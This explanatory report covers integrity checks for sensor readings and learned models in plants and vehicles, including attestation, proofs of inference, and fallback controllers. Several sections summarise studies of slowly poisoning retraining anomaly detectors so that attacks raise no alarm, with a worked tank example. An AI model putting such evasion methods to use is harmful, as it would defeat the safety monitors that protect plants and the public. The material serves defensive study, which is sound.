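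| Layer hashes (Javaheripi and Koushanfar) | Selected layers | Same run of the model | 0.1 to 1.8 ms on a Jetson computer | Other layers; 1 in 256 multiple changes |
| Encoded weights (Rahaman and colleagues) | Top bits of selected layers | As the weights load | 0.41% more chip area for a version that only detects errors | Other layers; too many errors in one group |
| Known answers | Whole computation, but only for the tested inputs | Up to the interval between tests | One extra run per test | Backdoors; changes undone between tests |

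### Attestation and trusted execution

All these checks run on the computer that may be compromised. Remote attestation gives an outside verifier, such as the manufacturer's server, signed evidence of what a device has loaded:

1. As the computer starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and the last program hashes the model.
2. A security chip combines each hash with the value it already holds and stores the result. Software can add to this record but can't erase it without a restart.
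3. The verifier sends the device a new random number.
4. The chip signs the stored value and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the stored value with the one expected for the approved software and model.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing old evidence. But the record describes the model only as it was when loaded, so it doesn't reflect a bit that flips afterward. The device can hash the model again to detect such a change, but the change would still go unnoticed until the next check.

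A trusted execution environment protects the model while it runs. The processor loads the program into isolated memory that even the operating system can't read or alter, and signs a hash of that program. The program hashes the model, runs it and signs each output with its own private key. The processor signs the matching public key along with the program's hash, so a verifier can link an output to the approved program.

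A trusted execution environment blocks ordinary malicious writes, but some designs encrypt the memory without checking that it is unchanged, so a flipped bit can garble a block of weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that trusted execution is fast but requires trusting the chip maker and the environment's implementation.

### Proving which weights produced an output

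Attestation can show that a computer loaded the right model file, but it doesn't prove that the weights in that file produced a particular output. A zero-knowledge proof can prove that they did without revealing the weights.

The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights. The computer running the model records every intermediate value and builds a proof that these values satisfy the model's equations. A verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. If a flipped bit has changed the output, the computer can't feasibly produce a valid proof.

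Checking takes much less work than running the model because the verifier uses random challenges. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a long sum. A method called sumcheck checks a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds, and a false sum would almost certainly fail one of them. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer, so several processors can prove different layers at once.

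Verifying a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing it usually takes much longer. The table shows some of the times that Xia and colleagues collected for language models, which process text in word fragments called tokens.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Server processor | 21.8 seconds per run |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Server processors | 0.34 to 0.47 seconds per token |
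| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 graphics processor | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 graphics processor | 0.019 seconds per token |

The systems differ in security level and input length, so the times aren't directly comparable. Attestable's reported time, from the company's blog, is much shorter than the others for a model of that size. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product, and judged that the proofs still needed research and development.

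A car that processes ten images a second would need a proof every tenth of a second to check each result before acting on it. Proofs are easier to use afterwards, for example to investigate an accident. But a manufacturer that has the weights can instead save the inputs and outputs, rerun the model on a trusted computer and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. A proof is therefore most useful when the verifier isn't allowed to see the weights, for example when a plant buys predictions from an outside company.

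## Why must data and models be checked together?

A second gauge can show that a level reading is wrong, and a hash can show that somebody has altered a model's weights. A residual depends on both the reading and the model, so a large one doesn't show which of them is at fault. In symbols,

r = y − f(u)

where y is the reading, f is the model and u is the model's inputs, such as flows and valve positions.

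Suppose a gauge on a storage tank reads a water level of 2.0 m and a learned model predicts 1.5 m. The residual, the difference between the two, is 0.5 m whether the water is at 1.5 m and the gauge is wrong, or the water is at 2.0 m and the model is wrong. The residual alone therefore cannot show which one is wrong.

Another explanation is a flow meter that reads too low, which would make a sound model predict too low a level. Or someone may have connected a new, unmetered inlet pipe, so every reading is correct and the model is unaltered but out of date. Spotorno and colleagues warn that sensor faults, disturbances and modelling errors can all produce the same residual.

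Further evidence can separate these explanations, as the table shows for the 0.5 m residual.

| Further evidence | False level reading | Model altered after approval | False flow reading | New unmetered inlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tape lowered into the tank | 1.5 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Hash of the model's weights | Matches | Doesn't match | Matches | Matches |
| Second flow meter on the known inlet | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees |

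Each column has a different pattern, so an engineer with all three results can tell which of the four causes is responsible, provided there is only one. No single row distinguishes all four.

### When both are corrupt

The reading and the model may also both be corrupt. The next table shows what each check would find in the four combinations.

| Reading | Model | Residual | Independent level measurement | Hash of the model |
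|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Small | Agrees | Matches |
| Corrupt | Sound | Large, unless the error is small enough to hide in the noise | Disagrees | Matches |
| Sound | Corrupt | Large for the inputs the corruption affects | Agrees | Matches only if the corruption happened before approval |
| Corrupt | Corrupt | Can be small | Disagrees | Matches only if the corruption happened before approval |

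The last row shows the most dangerous case. If the gauge falsely reads 2.0 m and a corrupt model also predicts 2.0 m, the residual is zero. The hash check still detects a model that someone altered after approval, but if the training data was corrupt, only the independent measurement reveals the problem.

An attacker can corrupt both the sensor data and the model by falsifying a single gauge's readings, because those readings may later become training data.

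### Readings train the detector that judges them

Plants retrain anomaly detectors to keep up with drift. If, as a precaution, they leave out readings that raised an alarm, the detector's own output determines what it is trained on next. An error it misses then enters the training data and can make the next error harder to detect.

Suppose a simple detector stores only the tank's average level, 1.5 m, as its reference and raises an alarm when a reading differs from it by more than 0.10 m. Every week, the plant moves the reference halfway towards the latest week's average. An attacker makes the gauge read 0.09 m above the reference for a week. This raises no alarm, and the reference rises by 0.045 m. The attacker then makes the gauge read 0.09 m above the new reference, and repeats this each week.

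After nine updates, the reference is 1.905 m. A reading of 2.0 m no longer raises an alarm, although the water is still at 1.5 m. Every reading used for training passed the detector's test, and the plant itself approved every update.

### What a little attack data does to a detector

Attack data can also enter the training set in one step, through labelling mistakes like those described earlier. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues measured the effect on eleven detectors, using the SWaT water treatment recordings. They trained each detector on normal data, then repeated the training after contaminating that data in one of three ways:

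- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack readings, labelled as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- Feature noise adds small random errors to some of the normal readings.

Contamination equaled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training set. For most detectors, 1% meant about 2,800 attack readings among 277,000 normal ones. The table shows the F1 score after training on clean data and the largest drop in that score across the twelve combinations of contamination method and amount.

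| Detector | What it measures | F1 after clean training | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 successive readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a reading is compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles between a reading and its neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Simple autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
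| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | How unusual each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Clusters | Distance from groups of normal readings | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
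| Robust covariance | Distance from an average that excludes outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Random injection lowered F1 scores the most. At 1% injection, the LSTM autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.881 to 0.440, and the nearest-neighbour detector's fell from 0.848 to 0.335. PCA's F1 fell by at most 0.045 in any condition.

How the detectors work helps explain the difference. A nearest-neighbour detector treats an attack reading as normal if its training data contains as few as five similar ones. PCA summarises the whole training set in a few directions, which a small share of unusual readings may hardly change.

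The isolation forest performed no worse after training on contaminated data, but it missed 42% of attack readings even after clean training, compared with 31% for PCA and 20% for the LSTM autoencoder. Still, PCA's worst F1 was about 0.77, so it would be a better choice than the LSTM autoencoder for a plant that can't rule out such contamination.

In small amounts, similarity-targeted injection was often less harmful than random injection, but at 10% it severely degraded the performance of several detectors that rely on distances or neighbours. Feature noise had little effect. Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level, 15% of each sensor's usual variation, so this result doesn't cover a steady bias or coordinated errors in several sensors.

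The study is also limited because it used one data set and did not optimise any of its contamination to deceive a particular detector. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberate poisoning did distort PCA-based detectors. They also set every alarm threshold using clean data with labelled attacks, which few plants have. In a real plant, the same mistake could contaminate both the training data and the data used to set the threshold.

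For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the readings were split at random between training and testing. An injected reading could therefore come from the same attack as a test reading and be only a second away from it. This probably exaggerated the damage to detectors that look for similar readings. The LSTM autoencoder was tested more strictly, with the readings kept in order, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

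The researchers also tuned the detectors unevenly. They tried 426 versions of the simple autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, but left most other detectors near their default settings. They chose the final versions of both autoencoders partly for their resistance to similarity-targeted injection, but this selection did not protect the LSTM autoencoder from random injection.

### Slow poisoning of detectors that retrain

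Ozbek and colleagues contaminated the data only once, but an attacker who poisons a detector over several rounds of retraining can adjust each step to what the detector has already learned.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reported that an autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT data. Later that year, however, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, found that poisoning could hide most of the seven SWaT attacks they selected.

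In one threat model, the attacker controls one sensor in a plant and knows everything about the plant's attack detector, including when it retrains. The plant retrains the detector only on data that raised no alarm, so the attacker submits sequences of false readings that move gradually from normal behaviour towards the planned attack, each a small enough change to raise no alarm. The retrained detector must also keep working on normal data, or the operators would notice false alarms.

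The number of false sequences needed to hide an attack depended strongly on the detector's settings. When the detector examined two readings at a time, the simpler of two poisoning methods hid all seven attacks with 1 to 11 false sequences. When the detector examined 30 at a time, the same method hid six attacks and needed 5 to 39. Lower alarm thresholds also made poisoning harder and made some attacks impossible to hide. Examining 30 readings at a time instead of one reduced the average F1 only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828.

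Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors side by side on artificial signals, one with a window of 2 readings and the other with 22. Either could raise an alarm.

| Size of the hidden attack | False sequences to deceive the 2-reading detector | To deceive the 22-reading detector | To deceive both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Larger | 8 | 5 | 62 |

The attacker still succeeded, but 62 false sequences amount to about six times the original training data. Such a long attack gives operators more time to discover it by other means.

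These tests used recorded or artificial data, which can't react to an attack. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, therefore poisoned a detector on a running simulation of a chemical plant. They tested four attacks, each designed to shut the plant down. Without poisoning, the attacks raised between 73 and 349 alarms. After poisoning with 4 to 11 false sequences, three of the attacks raised no alarms, and the fourth raised them only shortly before the shutdown.

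This also took a lot of work in the simulation. The plant's controllers reacted to the false readings by changing other signals, which could trigger alarms or shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to train additional models on many simulated runs to predict these reactions. An attacker without an accurate simulation of the target plant would find this much harder.

Using a different type of detector also helped. False sequences designed to poison an autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a convolutional network in all 70 configurations tested. However, they reduced the convolutional network's residual about as much as the autoencoder's, so a longer poisoning campaign might have worked.

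### The updating dilemma

A detector that updates its reference may learn to treat an attack as normal. Plants can't avoid this danger by never retraining, because a detector with a frozen reference goes out of date, as the August 2026 residual study showed. Kravchik and colleagues also cite a comparison of two recordings made at different times on the same testbed, in which drift rendered a detector trained on the older recording useless.

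Leaving readings that raised alarms out of the training data doesn't resolve this, because it selects readings by how fast they change, not why they change. If engineers install a larger pump, the flow changes suddenly and the detector rejects the data it most needs to learn from. If an attacker changes a reading slowly enough, the detector accepts the false values.

A plant can limit the total change by also comparing each new reference with the original approved one. In the storage tank example, a limit of 0.20 m would stop the attack at the fifth weekly update, when the reference would reach 1.725 m. Genuine drift would eventually reach the limit too. An engineer would then have to find out why the level had changed, using maintenance records or an independent measurement, before approving a new reference.

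### A joint design

Errors can also pass from one part of a system to the next without any part breaking down. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planning software then pulled the car over instead of keeping it still. Yang, Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should examine the whole life cycle of such systems instead of evaluating components in isolation.

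A joint design could keep the separate checks on readings and models, and add four measures that connect them.

For each decision, the system stores a single record of the reading, the time, the gauge's calibration and firmware versions, the model's hash and the model's output. Hashes chain these entries together, as in the historian records described earlier. A separate computer should hold a copy of the latest hash so that an intruder can't rewrite the whole chain unnoticed. At 200 bytes per entry and one decision a second, the record grows by about 17 megabytes a day. CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, advise plants to log the timestamps, inputs and outputs of their AI systems.

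The versions in the record must be the ones the decision used. If an operator pauses a conveyor just after a monitor approves a command, the command may still arrive and restart the conveyor. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues studied this problem with software controllers in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). A check that used a copy of the plant's state always left a gap, and missed pauses that came between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted.

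One solution is to attach a version number for the relevant state to each command. The controller carries out the command only if its own version number still matches. The number should cover only the data on which the decision depends, because with one number for the whole plant, unrelated changes could cancel every valid command. Engineers could extend this idea by also attaching the model's hash and the calibration version.

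New readings are held in quarantine for a fixed period before they can enter the training data. The quarantine should last longer than the interval between independent measurements, so that every reading used for training comes from a period that has since been checked against one.

A check outside the learned model could be a float switch, a measuring tape or a physics-based test whose settings don't change during retraining. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to verify AI outputs with other sensors and their own senses.

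Firmware, calibration and model depend on one another. Suppose engineers correct a gauge that read 0.2 m too low, then retrain the model on the corrected readings. If they later restore only the old model, its predictions will be 0.2 m too low even though its file is genuine. Engineers should therefore store combinations they have tested together and restore all three parts at once.

### One attack, step by step

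Suppose the storage tank's detector still has a reference of 1.5 m and an alarm limit of 0.10 m. The plant retrains it weekly but quarantines new readings for five weeks before training on them. A technician measures the level with a tape about every four weeks, on an unannounced day.

1. On day 1, someone tampers with the cable between the sensing element and its electronics, and the gauge starts to read 0.09 m too high. The gauge signs the false readings as usual, and they raise no alarm.
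2. The false readings go into quarantine. The weekly updates continue to use older data, so the reference stays at 1.5 m and the attacker can't increase the error much without causing an alarm.
3. On day 25, the technician measures 1.50 m while the gauge reads 1.59 m.
4. Engineers consult the record. The model's hash was correct for every decision, and rerunning the approved model on the stored inputs gives the same outputs. The calibration and firmware versions haven't changed either. This points to the sensing element or its cable.
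5. Daily averages in the record show that the readings rose by 0.09 m on day 1. The engineers remove all readings since then from quarantine and keep the current model, because none of those readings entered its training data.

Without quarantine, three weekly updates would already have raised the reference to 1.635 m. The engineers would have had to replace the detector as well as repair the cable.

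The joint design didn't prevent the original error, which lasted 25 days. A test that adds up residuals, such as CUSUM, might have found it sooner. Quarantine also keeps the detector at least five weeks behind genuine changes in the plant.

### The case for keeping checks separate

Separate checks are easier to verify than a joint monitor. A program that compares two hashes is short, and engineers can test it thoroughly without knowing anything about water levels. A joint monitor has to handle sensor data, model versions, maintenance records and many combinations of results. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that adding AI makes plants more complex and can create new routes for attackers. A monitor connected to every gauge and model could add another such route.

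A joint monitor can also become a common point of failure. If two independent checks each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1%. If both run on a computer that the attacker controls in 2% of attacks, they miss about 3%, mostly because of the shared computer.

Putting the checks in separate programs doesn't fully avoid this, because the programs may share sensors and hardware, like the small models discussed earlier. Spotorno and colleagues add that modules can share data preparation, training data and development tools. Even so, it seems safer to run the checks separately and combine only their results and records. If the joint monitor fails, the hash comparison and the float switch should still be able to raise their own alarms.

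There is little direct evidence for joint checking. The closest results here come from Kravchik and colleagues, who found that an attacker needed up to 62 false sequences against two detectors together, but no more than 8 against either alone. Both detectors examined the same readings and neither checked the model's weights, so the experiment supports using several detectors more than checking data and models jointly. A fair test would give a joint monitor and a set of separate checks the same sensors, attacks and false alarm rate, then compare how much damage an informed attacker could do under each.

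### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require protection for both data and models. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle, and should be resilient to errors and faults.

Paragraph 5, which activeMind.legal reproduces, deals with attacks specific to AI. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

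- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

The paragraph doesn't require joint checks, so a developer could address each threat separately. Paragraph 4 is more relevant to the retraining problem. It requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

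These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in a 2026 amendment to the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

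Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published in 2024, doesn't apply directly to cars, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles.

Developers also lack detailed guidance on how to comply. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management.

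## What should a system do when a check fails?

Detecting a false reading or an altered model prevents harm only if the system responds in time. Ferreira and colleagues point out that research on monitors for learned perception focuses on detecting errors, even though a safety monitor must also trigger a corrective action.

### The time budget

A response works only if

detection time + decision time + response time < time until the process becomes unsafe

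Suppose the gauge on the tank from the first section, which fills at 1 mm a second, sticks just below the 0.8 m mark while the inlet is open. The controller never closes the valve, and the water reaches the brim five minutes after the gauge sticks. The CUSUM test described earlier raises an alarm after about six seconds. If an operator takes two minutes to check a sight glass and the valve takes 30 seconds to close, the response is complete after 156 seconds, which leaves 144 seconds to spare.

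An operator who has to drive 20 minutes to the site would arrive too late, so the controller would have to close the valve itself. That takes 36 seconds in total, and the water rises by at most 36 mm.

A car has far less time. At 60 km/h, it travels 16.7 m a second and needs about 20 m to brake to a stop. Suppose its camera detects a pedestrian 40 m ahead and its lidar does not. If the software takes 0.3 seconds to confirm the disagreement and 0.2 seconds to choose a response, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage, the car travels about 12 m before it starts to slow. It stops about 8 m short of the pedestrian. With one more second of delay, it would hit the pedestrian at about 39 km/h. A driver who needs three seconds to take over would be too late, because the car covers 50 m in that time.

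### Choosing a response

| Response | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the sensor | Evidence of which sensor is false, and enough others to determine the state | The system may exclude a healthy sensor |
| Replace its value with an estimate | A model of the process and a trustworthy starting point | The estimate gets worse with time |
| Restrict operation | A slower or narrower way of operating that is safe with less information | Less output, even after a false alarm |
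| Switch to a fallback controller | A tested controller, sound sensor data and an early enough switch | The fallback may share the fault |
| Stop | A safe place or condition in which to stop | Stopping can create a new danger |
| Hand over to a person | Time, independent information and practice | People react slowly and may lack the skills |

Excluding a sensor is the least disruptive response, but the readings may not show which sensor is wrong, as with the three pipe meters. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) develops a method for computing safe commands when several states remain plausible, a case where a safety filter designed for a single estimate doesn't directly apply. Sometimes the tank's controller doesn't need to know which gauge is right. If one reads 0.6 m and another 1.0 m, closing the inlet prevents a spill in either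 case.

*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) distinguishes shallow recovery from deep recovery. In shallow recovery, the system replaces a false reading with an estimate, which it calculates from an earlier state using the equations of the process. That state must come from before the attack, which may have begun well before the alarm. In deep recovery, a dedicated controller also steers the process back to safety.

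How long an estimate stays useful depends on the process. If the tank's inlet delivers 5% more water than the model assumes, the estimated level falls behind the true level by 3 mm for every minute of filling. After 100 minutes of filling, the error would equal the 0.3 m between the high mark and the brim. In a car, the acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² from the earlier example produces a position error of almost 3 m after 24 seconds, which is enough to put the car in the wrong lane.

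Restricting operation gives the other responses more time. At 30 km/h, the car in the example would need about 11 m to stop, including the 0.7-second delay, compared with 32 m at 60 km/h. The software can use this option only if it can detect that its information has become less reliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component with doubtful results report an "unknown" or degraded status instead of passing them on as facts.

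### Tests of recovery after sensor attacks

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) compares four recovery methods for robotic vehicles. Its own method, DeLorean, identifies which sensors are under attack before starting recovery. The table shows how many missions succeeded and how many ended in a crash.

| Method | Two sensors attacked | Four or more sensors attacked |
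|---|---|---|
| SSR | 20% succeeded, 56% crashed | All crashed |
| PID-Piper | 20% succeeded, 64% crashed | All crashed |
| LQR-O | 86% succeeded (average for one to three sensors), none crashed | 82% succeeded, 4% crashed |
| DeLorean | All succeeded | 85% succeeded, 4% crashed |

SSR succeeded in 64% of missions with one sensor under attack, so a test with only one false sensor would have greatly overstated its performance. DeLorean's advantage over LQR-O also nearly disappears when the attacker falsifies four or more sensors, probably because few correct readings remain.

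A vehicle can avoid a crash and still fail its mission. *SpecGuard* (2024) reports recovery from 92% of attacks on single sensors. In the other 8%, the vehicle ended up more than 5 m from its target but did not crash. A 5 m error may be acceptable for a drone over an empty field, but not for a car in a lane. When attacks targeted GPS and the gyroscope together, the vehicle broke the rules of its mission in 24% of 600 runs, almost twice the rate for single sensors.

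### Fallback controllers and the Simplex architecture

A learned controller may perform well even though no one can prove it is safe. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, lets engineers use such a controller anyway. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in control. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers and to update them while a system was running.

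The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a learned controller runs the tank, and the safe controller only closes the inlet. The valve takes 30 seconds to close, so the water can rise another 30 mm after the switch. The monitor therefore has to switch by the time the water reaches 1.07 m, or 1.05 m if the gauge may be wrong by 20 mm. No command the learned controller gives below that level can cause a spill, even if an attacker has altered its weights.

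This protection depends on the gauge being accurate. If it reads 0.3 m too low, water at the brim reads as 0.8 m, well below the limit, so the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. Switching would not reliably help, because a fallback that uses the same reading would act on the same error. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in cyber-physical systems, concludes that Simplex protects mainly against faults in controllers and their firmware, and does not address sensor spoofing.

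A float switch near the brim would solve the tank's problem if it closed the valve through its own wiring. More generally, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of the same component can fail together because they share design faults, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces this risk. It applies the Simplex idea to perception by using a simpler method to check for hazards the learned model may have missed.

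*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a design in which a verified fallback module takes over as soon as a detector reports a fault or compromise in the main module. The switch can happen long before the vehicle is in danger, but an attack that evades the detector never triggers it. A monitor that checks the physical limit doesn't need to identify the cause of the problem, but it acts later. A system can use both triggers.

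The two controllers can also fail together if the same malicious message crashes both. *Systemization of Knowledge* describes a design called BFT++ in which the backup receives each input after a short delay. If a message crashes the main controller, the backup has not processed it yet and can take over. Physical inertia makes the delay tolerable in slow processes. During a one-second delay, the tank loses 1 mm of water, but a car at 60 km/h travels 17 m.

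### False alarms across a fleet

An automatic response also acts on false alarms. Suppose a million vehicles each drive for an hour a day and run one check a second. At a false alarm rate of one per million checks,

1,000,000 vehicles × 3,600 checks ÷ 1,000,000 = 3,600 false alarms a day

Each car has a false alarm about once every nine months, which its owner might accept. But if every alarm causes an emergency stop, 3,600 cars a day will brake for no reason, some of them on motorways.

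Real attacks are probably much rarer than false alarms. If the whole fleet has 3,600 false alarms and one attack a day, and the check always detects the attack, only one alarm in 3,601 is genuine. An emergency stop on every alarm then makes sense only if a missed attack does at least 3,600 times as much harm as a needless stop. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise plants to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

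Reducing the fleet's false alarms to one a day would require a rate of one per 3.6 billion checks. That rate is hard to demonstrate before release. For 95% confidence, engineers would need about 11 billion checks without a false alarm, which would take three million hours of driving. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would need about ten years to drive that long.

Requiring two failed checks in a row reduces false alarms but delays every genuine response by a second. Successive checks usually aren't independent, because fog or a dirty lens lasts for more than a second. If half of all false alarms persist to the next check, the fleet would still have 1,800 a day, compared with about one every nine months if the checks were independent.

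A system should usually match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one failed check, a car could slow slightly and compare the doubtful sensor's readings with those of an independent sensor. It would brake hard only if the second sensor also indicated danger, or if there was too little time to compare them.

### Forced shutdowns and dangerous stops

An attacker can stop a system just by making its checks fail. Most of the defences in earlier sections can be exploited in this way. Altering an authenticated message makes the receiver reject it, and jamming can prevent a receiver from authenticating satellite data. The false lidar wall described earlier stopped a research vehicle directly. Repeated false alarms may do further damage if operators switch off the detector in response.

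Designers can limit the effect of a failed check by having the system disable only the functions that depend on whatever failed. A car whose satellite position fails a check can continue at a lower speed using lidar and lane markings. A plant can keep running on local controls if its central server fails a check. Alarms can also help identify the cause. If many cars fail the same satellite-position check on the same street, a nearby transmitter may be interfering with their signals.

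A forced shutdown can do serious harm. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis of the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, according to city traffic police cited in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). Some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside, unable to open the doors or afraid to step into heavy traffic. The article gives no cause, so the incident is not evidence of an attack or a failed integrity check, but it shows what could happen if one faulty update or central command stopped a whole fleet in place.

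A single car can also stop in the wrong place. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that became stranded at a rail crossing in November 2026. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through a gate arm to clear the tracks. A rule that keeps a car still after any fault would have kept it on the tracks. No train was reported to have hit the car.

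A car therefore needs enough working equipment to reach a safer place. If the nearest lay-by is 200 m away, the car takes 24 seconds to reach it at 30 km/h. As calculated above, a position estimated from motion sensors alone could have a 3 m error by then, so the fallback also needs a trustworthy way to detect the lane and any obstacles.

In a plant, a stop may only delay harm. Closing the tank's inlet at 0.8 m prevents a spill but leaves 1,600 litres in the tank. A pump that draws 2 litres a second would empty it in about 13 minutes, leaving customers without water.

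### Handing control to people

In guidance released in December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies advise plants to give every process that uses AI a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. They also advise plants to decide in advance how poor an AI system's outputs must be to trigger the failsafe, and to include ways to bypass or replace the system in their emergency procedures.

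The agencies are most cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend requiring a person to intervene at certain points, triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the state of the plant. This suits the tank, where an operator on site has minutes to respond. When a process can become unsafe within seconds, the automatic fallback has to act first, and the person can only review what it did.

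The agencies advise that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because a model can fabricate a plausible but false answer, and an operator who acts on it may damage equipment or create a hazard. They also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each plant to set its own thresholds.

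Oversight can cause needless downtime through false alarms. People who rely on AI may also lose the skills to run equipment without it, but keeping them involved in ordinary decisions helps preserve those skills.

Many plants may be unable to fall back on manual control for long. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know.

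The figure is therefore correct, but it measures what respondents believe about their own plants, and the largest group had no answer. It doesn't mean that the other 85% would fail. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, adds that seven vendors sponsored the survey and that several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

The 48-hour limit is a realistic test, because outages often last longer. In 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey, the affected facility or system was down for 8 to 30 days. Security executives were more optimistic in a separate, smaller survey, where all who answered expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised their office networks. The surveys asked different questions, so their results are hard to compare. But only 58% of the executives' emergency exercises required the participation of plant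 managers and frontline operators, who would have to run the plant by hand.
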